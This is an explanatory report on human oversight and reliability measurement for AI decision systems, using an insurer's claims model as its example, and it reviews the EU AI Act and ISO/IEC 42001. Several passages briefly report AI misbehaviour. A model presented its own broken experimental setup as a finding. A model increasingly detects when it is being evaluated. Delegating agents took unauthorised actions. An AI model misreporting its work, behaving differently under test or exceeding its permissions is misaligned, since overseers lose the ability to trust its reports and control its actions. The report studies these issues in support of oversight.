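### When review helps

Reviewers can catch a system's errors when they have evidence of their own. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child maltreatment hotline where a fault caused a risk tool to display some wrong scores. Staff generally followed the tool but were less likely to do so when the score was wrong, probably because they also had the details of the call. A claims handler could similarly check a system's output against photographs of the damage, but not if the system's summary is all they see.

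Reviewers also do better when they can check the evidence quickly. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked cases in which a court may rule against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. An AI assistant that cited the relevant documents made them faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate. This experiment shows that AI can help reviewers, but it is harder for reviewers to improve on AI.

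Reviewers in some organisations may know when not to override the system. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank, where bankers had the final say over AI investment advice. The researchers did not find the inefficient overriding that critics of human review expect.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites evidence that people rely less on AI if they have to make their own decision before they see its advice. But the doctors in Campagner and colleagues' seven studies all decided first, and many kept their wrong diagnoses after seeing the advice. The insurer should therefore test this rule on its own claims before making it compulsory.

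Another option is to split the question into smaller parts. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two most likely answers became more accurate where the model was right, but not where it was wrong. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answer. For example, the insurer could ask a handler whether the damage was sudden or gradual before showing her that the system had classed it as gradual and refused the claim.

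A better display may help reviewers less than it seems to. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for checking an AI agent's work. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final answers were no more accurate.

### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention, and sets conditions for each. To monitor a system, people must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. A surveyor's report doesn't help a handler if it is in another department's files, if she misses the key sentence on page 40, or if she misunderstands a technical term.

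People can intervene only if they have the authority, skill and willingness to do so, and if intervening is practical. Gaube and colleagues warn that staff who rely on AI can lose skill because they get less practice at the work they are supposed to check.

A lack of time can make human review impossible. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, people should review an action only if they have more time than a competent reviewer needs.

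The framework builds on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), in which Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues proposed the four conditions of causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They argue that a person who meets the first three is morally responsible for the outcome. They also warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that routinely ignores its reviewers.

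### Who gets the blame

Critics argue that a badly designed override can be worse than none, because it gives an organisation someone to blame. Gaube and colleagues describe overseers who are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so, and who become scapegoats for the failures of designers and managers. Sterz and colleagues report the related criticism that human oversight can make a flawed system look legitimate. Some critics therefore want evidence that people can oversee a system before any rule relies on them to do so.

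The Parliament Magazine gives the example of a self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in the United States in 2018. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes when it alerted its operator to take over, 0.2 seconds before the collision. Nobody could have acted on that alert in time, whatever the operator should have done earlier.

The same thing can happen in an office. A handler with 80 refusals to approve in a four-hour afternoon has three minutes for each, half the time she needs. Her name goes on every letter, and if one is wrong, the log shows that she approved it. By the reasoning of Sterz and colleagues, she is not fully responsible for an error she had no time to find, and the managers who set her workload are partly to blame.

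Defenders of human oversight can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. A claimant can contest a refusal only if somebody has the power to change it. A named person who has to give reasons makes the insurer accountable, and somebody must be able to stop the system when it fails. Gaube and colleagues count taking over from a failed system as the least demanding kind of effective oversight, because people don't have to be more accurate than the system while it is working normally.

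Contestability can also improve accuracy, because a high share of the decisions people appeal are wrong. Suppose that 150 customers appeal against refusals and 100 of them are right. If handlers granted only 60 of the valid appeals and wrongly granted all 50 others, the insurer would still make ten fewer errors than with no appeals process.

This reply is convincing for overrides that work, but it doesn't answer the critics' main complaint. A handler without the authority, time or information to change a decision cannot offer a claimant a real appeal either.

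### What an override control should measure

The number of overrides does not show whether review is working. The insurer's handlers made 528 overrides, 240 right and 288 wrong, and errors rose from 400 to 448. If 380 had been right and 148 wrong, the total would have been the same, but errors would have fallen to 168. An override control should instead measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overrule, and the time they take.

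For the first two, the insurer has to know each handler's decision before and after seeing the system's. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that hospitals record the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, and examine changes from correct to incorrect as well as useful corrections. The insurer can keep the same three records. Experienced colleagues then judge a random sample of the reviewed claims, as they do when they estimate the system's error rate. The sample must include claims where the handler accepted the system's decision, because those contain the errors the handler missed.

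Planting errors gives a quicker answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends mixing known faults into the reviewers' work and tracking how many they catch. It also recommends comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate, because someone who never overrules a system known to make mistakes is not really reviewing it. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because the insurer's handlers might catch 80% of planted typing mistakes and still miss most misread exclusions. The insurer should also plant correct decisions that look suspicious, to find out how often handlers wrongly overrule them, and make sure no planted decision reaches a customer.

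A small test gives only a rough figure. If handlers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from 46% to 72%. The insurer would need to combine several months of tests to judge the team, and more to judge any one handler.

Review times show whether the handlers could have reviewed the files properly. If a careful review takes six minutes and the median is 40 seconds, most handlers are not reading the files. When the insurer's handlers reviewed only refusals, they spent 200 hours removing 129 errors, or about an hour and a half per error. The insurer can compare this with the cost of improving the model.

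## Can the reliability of an AI system be measured and certified?

Since handlers miss some errors and introduce others, the insurer also needs to know how much it can rely on the system itself. Researchers can measure several parts of an AI system's reliability, such as whether it gives the same answer twice. An auditor can then certify that one version of the system met a declared level under stated conditions, but nobody can honestly certify that it is reliable in general.

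### Reliability, availability and accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes reliability in engineering as the probability that a system will do its job without failing, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Availability is the share of the time that a system is ready for use. If the insurer's system is available 99.9% of the time, it is down for about 44 minutes a month. That figure is the same whether the system decides 4% or 40% of claims wrongly. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers to one set of questions, usually with one attempt at each. It does not show whether the system would give the same answers tomorrow, or how it would handle claims unlike those in the test.

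The two security catalogues treat reliability only as a property of equipment. Control SI-13 in SP 800-53 requires an organisation to determine the mean time to failure of the components it selects and to have substitutes ready. Control 8.14 in ISO/IEC 27002 calls for enough redundancy, such as a second server, to meet the organisation's availability requirements. If two servers are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down at once only 0.01% of the time, or about four minutes a month.

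Neither method works for a system that runs without a fault but answers wrongly. The insurer's system makes 400 wrong decisions a month, or one every 1.8 hours on average. If customers sent in half as many claims, the interval would double, although the model would be no better. Failures per claim are therefore more informative than failures per hour. An identical backup model doesn't help either, because it makes the same mistakes.

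Redundancy has the same weakness. Suppose three copies of the model vote on each claim. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on about 0.5% of claims. But if all three misread the same flood exclusion, they will agree on the wrong answer, and the error rate could stay close to 4%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents that shared a model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate figures would not give their joint reliability.

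### What a reliability claim has to state

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. The envelope is the set of conditions that the claim covers, such as the expected users, inputs and tools. The insurer might state that its system wrongly decides fewer than 5% of home insurance claims in ordinary months, which would leave the week after a storm outside the envelope. If tests on claims from past storms showed an error rate of 9%, the insurer would have to state that figure separately or have its handlers decide storm claims.

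The definition of failure should cover more than wrong decisions. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single component seems to have failed. The insurer's system could do the same with last year's policy wording. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it is invalid. If the insurer's system rightly refused a claim but cited an exclusion that isn't in the policy, the claimant would not know what to contest.

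By the same definition, a system succeeds when it detects that it lacks evidence and passes the case to a person. An insurer that adopts this definition has to limit how many cases the system can pass on, because a system that passed on every case would never fail.

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that engineers can apply the classical definition to AI agents yet. An agent may come across web pages, tools and instructions that its designers never listed, and the field has not agreed on what counts as a failure. They therefore measure aspects of an agent's behaviour instead of calculating one probability. The insurer can apply the definition more easily because its system makes one kind of decision and past records show what claims to expect. It would lose that advantage if it turned the system into an agent that also negotiates with builders and sends payments.

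### Measuring the parts

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and propose twelve metrics for them.

| Part | How to measure it | A failure at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task several times and compare the results, the actions and the cost | The system refuses a claim on Monday and pays the same claim on Tuesday |
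| Robustness | Reword requests, change data formats or make tools fail, and see how far accuracy drops | It pays for a "burst pipe" but refuses a "pipe that burst" |
| Predictability | Compare the system's stated confidence with how often it is right | It reports 99% confidence in decisions that are right 80% of the time |
| Safety | Count broken rules and grade the harm | It sends one customer's bank details to another |

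One measure of the consistency of results is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which a task succeeds. The score is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half of them succeed. With five runs, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because the score doesn't measure whether the results are correct.

Two claims systems with the same 4% error rate can score differently on this metric. One might get the same 400 of 10,000 claims wrong in every run, which gives a score of 1. Another might have a 4% chance of error on every claim, which gives about 0.85. The insurer can study the first system's errors and perhaps trace them to one misread clause. If the second system refuses a valid claim, the customer could resubmit it and would probably be paid, while a neighbour with the same damage who didn't resubmit would get nothing.

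When an agent performs inconsistently, vendors can also choose which success rate to advertise. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each attempt has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only an 8% chance of succeeding in all five. A buyer should ask which of these figures an advertisement uses.

The robustness score is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. It can make a serious problem look small. If the insurer's system is right on 96% of claims in their original wording but only 90% after rewording, it scores 0.94, although its error rate has risen from 4% to 10%.

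Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the insurer's system reported 96% confidence in every decision and was right 96% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but a handler could not use the figure to choose which decisions to check. That requires discrimination, which means the system reports higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. The Brier score measures both together by averaging the squared gap between confidence and outcome.

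Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. They weight a minor violation at 0.25 and a severe one at 1. They leave this score out of the overall average because averaging could hide rare disasters, but the safety score itself can also hide them. An agent that commits minor violations in 2% of tasks scores 0.995, and so does one that commits severe violations in 0.5%. The insurer should therefore report severe violations separately.

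### Results for AI agents

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, including refunds and booking changes. The agents attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the tasks, changed data formats and made tools fail. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its finished work.

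Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when requests were reworded.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. The newest models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which would particularly worry an insurer.

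The Brier score depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues intend their metrics to be independent of it. An agent scores 0.76 if it is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. If it became right 96% of the time and always reported 96%, it would score 0.96 without being any better at recognising its own errors. Some of the small gain in overall reliability may therefore be a gain in accuracy. The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, a language model judged the safety violations, and the companies have since released stronger models.

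Reliability needs to be measured separately from capability for any model that makes mistakes, because it matters whether the model fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones. Some object that capable enough models will also be reliable, which Rabanser and colleagues concede is true of a model that never makes mistakes. They also accept that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool should produce different ideas on each run, but a claims system should treat the same claim the same way every time.

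### How errors compound

Small error rates matter more when an agent works in several steps. Suppose the insurer's agent takes 20 steps to settle a claim, from reading the form to sending the payment. If each step succeeds 96% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
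| 96% | 82% | 44% | 2% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To settle 90% of claims without a failed step, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.5% per step.

Real steps are rarely independent. If the agent failed every step on the same 4% of claims, perhaps because the forms were illegible, it would settle the other 96% correctly. If each failure fell on a different claim, it would settle only 20% correctly. Both results are possible with an average of 96% per step, so the insurer has to measure how often the agent settles whole claims correctly. If the steps were independent, but the agent checked its work along the way and repaired half of its failed steps, its success rate per step would rise to 98% and it would settle about 67% of claims correctly.

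A system with a high completion rate can still fail in other ways. Pan and colleagues cite research on agents that delegate work to other agents. In some hierarchies, longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions, even when the agents completed more of their tasks.

### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 15* page states that the instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as pricing health insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

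The Act does not define what level is "appropriate". Recital 74 ties it to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Article 15 leaves measurement methods to future benchmarks, which the European Commission is to encourage with the help of measurement authorities and other organisations.

A declared figure gives buyers something to compare with their own results, but the provider chooses the metric. The insurer's system is right on 96% of claims, but 15% of its refusals are wrong, and a provider would prefer to declare the first figure. The duty to declare also covers only accuracy, so a provider can meet it without revealing that the system's decision can change when someone rewords a claim. The insurer's claims system is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the insurer would have to demand these figures in its contract.

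ISO and IEC have published documents that can help a buyer specify the metric. ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022 covers the performance of systems that sort cases into categories, such as claims to pay and claims to refuse. According to the AAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a planned replacement will also cover systems that predict numbers, group similar cases or make recommendations. The insurer could use the replacement to assess a system that calculates how much to pay. ISO/IEC 25059:2023 is a quality model for AI systems and defines robustness. These documents help organisations describe and measure performance, but each organisation decides what level to require.

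An auditor cannot settle what level is sufficient with a simple checklist either. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates yes-or-no items, such as whether test evidence exists, from items that depend on context. The latter include whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use and whether the system performs reliably in real-world conditions.

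### Why a test figure may not hold in use

A model with excellent benchmark results can still do poor work in practice. Epoch AI, a research group, gives models tasks that its own staff do and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. None met that standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

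Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the leaders in an earlier round, tied on the staff tasks, each meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the index but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). An insurer that chose a model by its overall score could therefore pick the weaker one for its own work.

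Hong and colleagues offer several reasons for the gap between benchmark results and real work. Benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. At work, a model also has to gather context itself and notice when something has gone wrong. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

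The test may also be wrong. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On this smaller set, agents were more accurate and their confidence matched their results better, because they no longer lost marks for confident answers that were right. The insurer could make the same mistake by testing a model against its handlers' old claim decisions without checking whether those decisions were correct.

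A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model detects evaluations. This weakens its test results as evidence, especially about whether the model follows rules, though it does not prove that they are misleading. The insurer can reduce the problem by measuring errors on real claims and making its test claims look like real ones.

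### The argument over minimum levels

Supporters of minimum reliability levels want certificates that buyers can compare. If one insurer's certificate requires an error rate below 5% and another's sets no limit, a customer cannot tell which company decides claims better. Other industries already use limits, such as aviation's target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into real use.

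Opponents reply that the right level depends on the use. Poretschkin and colleagues point out that a system that analyses job applications needs different criteria from one that inspects car bodies. The amount of supervision also matters. By Rabanser and colleagues' reasoning, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person checks, but is unacceptable if it acts alone. A limit of 5% might be easy to meet for claims about delayed flights and impossible for disputed claims about flood damage, where even careful handlers disagree.

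A common limit also requires a common test, because two vendors can both report 96% accuracy even if one tested its model on much harder claims. If the standard's publisher released a shared set of test claims, vendors could train their models on it. If the publisher kept the claims secret, it would have to replace them regularly as policies and models changed.

Testing cannot confirm that a system meets a very low limit on severe failures. To show with 95% confidence that the insurer's system causes fewer than one disaster per million claims, the insurer would have to observe about three million claims without a disaster. At 10,000 claims a month, that would take 25 years. For failures this rare, it is more practical to restrict what the system can do, for instance by capping the payments it can make without approval.

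Opponents also argue that models change between audits. If an auditor visits in January and the vendor replaces the model in March, the January result describes a system that the insurer no longer uses. This is a good argument against relying on an annual certificate, whether or not the standard sets a minimum.

### A declared level, rechecked after each change

A middle course is to let each organisation declare the level of reliability it will meet, and to require it to meet that level and check again after every change. The insurer's declaration might look like this, with illustrative figures.

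| Part | Declared level | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fewer than 5% of decisions are wrong | Handlers judge a random sample |
| Consistency | The system makes the same decision in all five runs on at least 98% of claims | Software runs 500 past claims five times each |
| Robustness | Rewording changes the decision on no more than 2% of claims | Staff reword the same 500 claims |
| Predictability | The least confident tenth of decisions includes at least half of the wrong ones | Staff compare confidence scores with the handlers' judgements |
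| Severity | The system makes no payment above €5,000 without approval | Staff search the payment records and attempt larger payments in a test |

The consistency and robustness checks take little work because they compare the system's decisions with each other, so nobody has to work out the correct answers. Once staff have reworded the 500 claims, software can repeat both checks overnight after each change to the system. They cannot replace the accuracy check, because a system that refused every claim would pass both perfectly.

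Changes other than a new model are also reasons to repeat the checks. Pan and colleagues want organisations to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid. If the insurer adds a new exclusion to its flood policy, it should retest flood claims but can probably leave travel claims alone. Kapusta and colleagues likewise make a declaration of assurance depend on continued work to maintain it.

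The insurer can recheck the system only after changes it knows about. Its contract should require the vendor to announce new versions in advance and keep the old one running until the checks are complete. The insurer can also run the same 50 claims through the system every morning, because a sudden shift in the decisions would suggest that the vendor has changed something without notice.

The main weakness of this approach is that an organisation can declare a level that is easy to meet. An insurer that declared an error rate of 20% would pass its audit every year. Publishing the declarations would let customers and regulators see such a figure and ask for a better one. A regulator could also set a minimum reliability for a particular use, such as refusing home insurance claims, and test every insurer's system on the same secret set of claims.

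## Does ISO/IEC 42001 fill the gap?

ISO/IEC 42001 fills part of the gap. It requires an organisation to examine how its AI systems could harm people, and its controls cover testing and monitoring. However, human override and error rates appear only in the guidance, and each organisation sets its own targets. The insurer could therefore hold a valid certificate even if its system decided 400 claims a month wrongly.

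### What the standard adds to the shared clauses

ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. India has adopted it word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024). Clauses 4 to 10 follow the same outline as ISO/IEC 27001, but they address different risks.

If the insurer's model wrongly refuses a claim and no one has tampered with it, the error falls outside the risk assessment in ISO/IEC 27001. Under clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, however, the insurer must assess the possible consequences of AI risks for "the organization, individuals and societies". Those consequences include a customer not receiving money she is owed.

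This clause has one weakness, which is that the organisation looks for risks that affect its own AI objectives. An insurer whose only objective was to cut costs might not count wrong refusals among them. Clause 6.1.4 largely fixes this by requiring an AI system impact assessment. The organisation must determine what the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies, document the result, and consider it in the risk assessment. It must repeat the impact assessment at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes. The insurer would have to consider the effect on a family refused money for a flooded home, even if the refusal saved the company money.

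Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups.

| Group | Number of controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies related to AI | 3 | AI policy |
| A.3 Internal organization | 2 | Reporting of concerns |
| A.4 Resources for AI systems | 5 | Human resources |
| A.5 Assessing impacts of AI systems | 4 | AI system impact assessment process |
| A.6 AI system life cycle | 9 | AI system verification and validation |
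| A.7 Data for AI systems | 5 | Quality of data for AI systems |
| A.8 Information for interested parties of AI systems | 4 | Communication of incidents |
| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Intended use of the AI system |
| A.10 Third-party and customer relationships | 3 | Suppliers |

As with ISO/IEC 27001, the Statement of Applicability must give a reason for each control the organisation leaves out, so an insurer that decides not to monitor its claims system has to write down why.

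Annex B contains 25 pages of guidance on the controls. Although the annex is labelled "normative", nearly all of it uses "should" or "can". ISO's drafting rules use "should" for recommendations and reserve "shall" for requirements. Clause 6.1.3 requires an organisation to consider the guidance, but Annex B allows the organisation to change it or replace it with its own methods. The Statement of Applicability need not record which parts the organisation followed.

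### The controls on testing, monitoring and use

Six controls bear most directly on override, error rates and reliability. The second column below applies to an organisation that has selected the control.

| Control | What it must do | What is only guidance | What it decides itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4 AI system verification and validation | Define and document verification and validation measures, and specify criteria for their use | Acceptable error rates, representative test data, release criteria | Which tests to run and what error rate to accept |
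| A.6.2.6 AI system operation and monitoring | Define and document what the system's ongoing operation needs | Error rates as a metric, checks for drift, comparison with work done without AI | What to measure, how often, and what result is acceptable |
| A.6.2.8 AI system recording of event logs | Decide when to keep event logs, and keep them at least while the system is in use | Times of use, input data, outputs outside the intended range | Which events to log and for how long |
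| A.9.2 Processes for responsible use of AI systems | Define and document these processes | Required approvals, monitoring costs, legal requirements | What the processes are |
| A.9.3 Objectives for responsible use of AI system | Identify and document objectives | Reliability as an objective, reviewers with authority to override | Which objectives to adopt, and whether anyone reviews decisions |
| A.9.4 Intended use of the AI system | Ensure that use matches the intended uses and the accompanying documentation | Human oversight where the documentation calls for it | Less than under the other controls, if the documentation is specific |

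The standard improves most on the security catalogues in validation before use. A.6.2.4 requires the insurer to document how it will test its claims system. A.6.2.5 (AI system deployment) requires it to ensure that the system meets "appropriate requirements" before it goes live, but the insurer chooses those requirements. If it accepts an error rate of up to 10%, a system with a 9% error rate passes. If a system fails its criteria, the guidance recommends that the organisation reconsider the intended use or manage the deficiencies, so the organisation could still deploy it.

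The main sentence of the monitoring control uses "shall", but the next one, which lists performance monitoring as part of the minimum, uses "should". Most auditors would probably expect some performance monitoring, but the organisation still decides what "performance" means. The logistics company TVS, for example, measured usage but not correctness.

The guidance on this control is much better than the control itself. It recommends that organisations choose metrics suited to the task, set an acceptable value for each, test under realistic conditions and watch for drift. It also recommends comparing the system with existing non-AI processes, which might show the insurer that its handlers used to get 6% of claims wrong. But the guidance doesn't explain how to calculate the uncertainty of an error rate, or what to do when two experts disagree about the right answer.

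As an example of a metric, the guidance offers the F1 score, which combines false positives and false negatives in one number. If a wrong refusal is a false positive, as before, the formula is

F1 = 2 × right refusals / (2 × right refusals + wrong refusals + wrong payments)

The insurer's system makes 1,700 right refusals, 300 wrong refusals and 100 wrong payments a month, so its F1 is 3,400 / 3,800, or 0.895. The hypothetical new version makes 1,790 right refusals, 390 wrong refusals and 10 wrong payments, so its F1 is 0.899. The score goes up, although 90 more customers a month lose money they are owed. The guidance tells organisations to consider the impact of each kind of error before they settle on F1. An insurer that did this carefully would choose a different metric, but one that copied the example could approve the worse version.

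Measured reliability gets the least attention. Annex B mentions reliability as an objective an organisation might adopt and as a requirement it might base its tests on. Neither annex contains a measure of whether a system gives the same answer twice.

### Does the standard require human oversight?

Many websites claim that ISO/IEC 42001 fills the gap. safeaipro's *AI human oversight* calls human oversight "a key requirement" of the standard. Sprinto, a company that sells compliance software, tells organisations that they must show auditors who can intervene and how, with evidence such as approvals and training records.

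The text does not support the claim in this form. The phrase "human oversight" occurs only in Annex B, not in clauses 4 to 10 or any of the 38 controls. Annex B mentions it as an example of an area that may need defined roles, a topic for impact assessments, and something to consider when designing a system. The strongest passage, in the guidance on A.9.3, describes human reviewers who check the system's outputs and have the authority to override its decisions, but it presents them as an option, with the words "This can include".

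An insurer could therefore conform to the standard without letting anyone overrule its claims system. It would document objectives such as fairness and transparency, treat the risk of wrongly refusing claims by testing the model more thoroughly, and record its reasons. An auditor might doubt that this was enough, but could not point to a control that requires an override.

Human oversight can still become binding on a particular organisation. If the insurer's risk assessment finds that people must review refusals, the review becomes a necessary control. Clause 8.1 then requires the insurer to carry it out, monitor whether it works, and consider corrective action if it doesn't. Sprinto's advice fits such an organisation, because an auditor would want evidence of a control it has adopted.

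A.9.4 can also require an insurer that has selected it to ensure that a person approves every refusal, if the vendor's instructions call for this. The guidance on A.8.2 (System documentation and information for users) suggests that vendors explain "how and when to override the system", but this too is optional. If a vendor's instructions don't cover overrides, the insurer has no instructions on them to follow under A.9.4.

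An organisation that adopted all the guidance on oversight would still fall short of the model override control described earlier. Annex B recommends authority, training and suitable tools for reviewers, but it sets no deadline for a reversal and does not call for a drill or for enough staff to take over while the system is off.

### A certificate for the organisation

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system. ISO/IEC 42006 sets the rules for the bodies that issue these certificates. Their auditors examine policies, plans, records and working practices, but they do not certify that a particular AI system is accurate, safe or secure.

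One insurer may limit its error rate to 2% and another to 15%, and both can receive the same certificate if they document their limits, monitor their systems and act on the results. McIntosh and colleagues passed the standard in four of seven risk areas based on its text, and likewise did not judge the performance of any system.

The certificate may not cover the system a customer cares about. Under clause 4.3, the organisation decides which of its activities fall within the management system. It must consider the issues that affect it and the requirements of interested parties, and document the result. An insurer might include its customer service chatbot and leave its claims system for a later year, and a client who sees only the certificate's logo on a website would not know that the claims system was left out.

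### The case for letting organisations set their own targets

Defenders of the standard can reply that it was never meant to set a limit on error rates. ISO and IEC wrote it for organisations of any size in fields as different as health, defence, transport and finance, and no single limit would suit them all. A management system standard is meant to make each organisation choose a suitable target and meet it.

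The clauses do impose requirements on an organisation that sets a target for its error rate. If the insurer adopts an error rate below 5% as an AI objective, clause 6.2 requires it to monitor the rate, name who is responsible and decide how to evaluate the results. Clause 9.1 requires it to choose methods that give valid results, so an auditor could object to a sample of only 20 claims. Top management must review trends in the measurements. If staff stop taking samples, the internal auditors should report a nonconformity, which the insurer must correct.

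This is a good answer to the complaint that the standard contains no number. But the process depends on the insurer choosing an error rate as an objective, and nothing requires it to. Objectives must be measurable only "if practicable", as in ISO/IEC 27001. The insurer must also have criteria for which risks are acceptable, but it could probably satisfy an auditor by rating the risk of wrong refusals as "medium" and accepting it.

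The reply also doesn't help buyers who treat the certificate as evidence about a system. A corporate client would learn more by asking the insurer what the certificate covers, which controls the insurer selected, what error rate it set and what rate it measured. The standard supports part of this request, because it requires an organisation to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate". The insurer decides what is appropriate, so the client should put the request in its contract.

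### CEDAR-42001: a diagnosis beside each audit finding

In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) propose an audit method that keeps the ordinary finding of whether an organisation conforms and adds a separate diagnosis of how well the organisation carries out each practice. They designed it for AI systems that control physical machines, such as robots and self-driving cars.

Surve and colleagues broke clauses 4 to 10 into 159 audit questions. For each one, an assessor records the evidence, how far the organisation meets the requirement, and how serious a failure would be. In the first stage, software applies 26 rules to these judgements and returns conformity, an opportunity for improvement, a minor or major nonconformity, or "not assessed".

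The second stage leaves that finding unchanged and adds four pieces of information:

- the part of the system concerned, which is either governance or one of seven layers, including sensing, decision-making and human supervision
- the maturity of the practice, on a scale from "Initial" to "Optimized", and the weakness that keeps it from the next level
- the maturity it should have, given the harm a failure could cause
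- a recommended action.

To find the maturity level, the assessor scores five things from 0 to 4: whether records link decisions to the requirement, whether staff apply the practice consistently, whether anyone monitors it, whether it improves after problems, and whether the different parts of the system coordinate. For example, a company with a sound written procedure that nobody has checked since it was adopted could conform to the clause and still score poorly on monitoring.

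The researchers tested the method on Meridian Robotics, an invented maker and operator of mobile robots, whose documents they wrote themselves. Meridian handled conventional safety well, with an independent emergency stop, tested stopping distances and a process for learning from near misses, but it managed AI poorly. It did not monitor its models' performance in use, had not defined procedures for human oversight or remote operation, and had left the communication network that carried the stop commands out of its management system. Its Statement of Applicability also listed some controls as implemented without evidence that they were operating.

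Of the 159 findings, 143 (89.9%) were conformities, one was an opportunity for improvement, eight were minor nonconformities and seven were major ones. Surve and colleagues then rated the assurance behind each conformity by averaging its scores for monitoring, improvement and coordination. Only 49 of the 143 (34.3%) rated "high". They repeated the calculation with other definitions of "high".

| Definition of high assurance | Conforming findings that reach it |
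|---|---|
| Average of the three scores is at least 2.5 | 49 (34.3%) |
| Average is at least 2.25 | 63 (44.1%) |
| Average is at least 2.75 | 32 (22.4%) |
| Average is at least 2.5 and no score is below 2 | 43 (30.1%) |
| Average of all five scores is at least 2.5 | 66 (46.2%) |

Most conformities fell short under every definition. But we can learn little about real companies from the size of the gap, because the researchers wrote the evidence, scored it and chose the thresholds. Two of the three scores in the main definition, monitoring and coordination, were also Meridian's lowest, averaging 1.86 and 1.65 out of 4. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require the kind of coordination the study scored, so a company could lose marks even if it did everything the standard requires. Surve and colleagues present the study as a test of whether every stage of the method works, but it triggered only nine of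 the 26 rules for findings.

The assessor assigned 127 of the 159 findings to governance and only 32 to the seven layers of the robots and their supervision. None of the seven major nonconformities was in the human supervision layer, although Meridian had no defined procedures for human oversight. The weakness may have been recorded as a minor nonconformity or under governance, but the result is what one would expect from a standard whose requirements do not mention human oversight.

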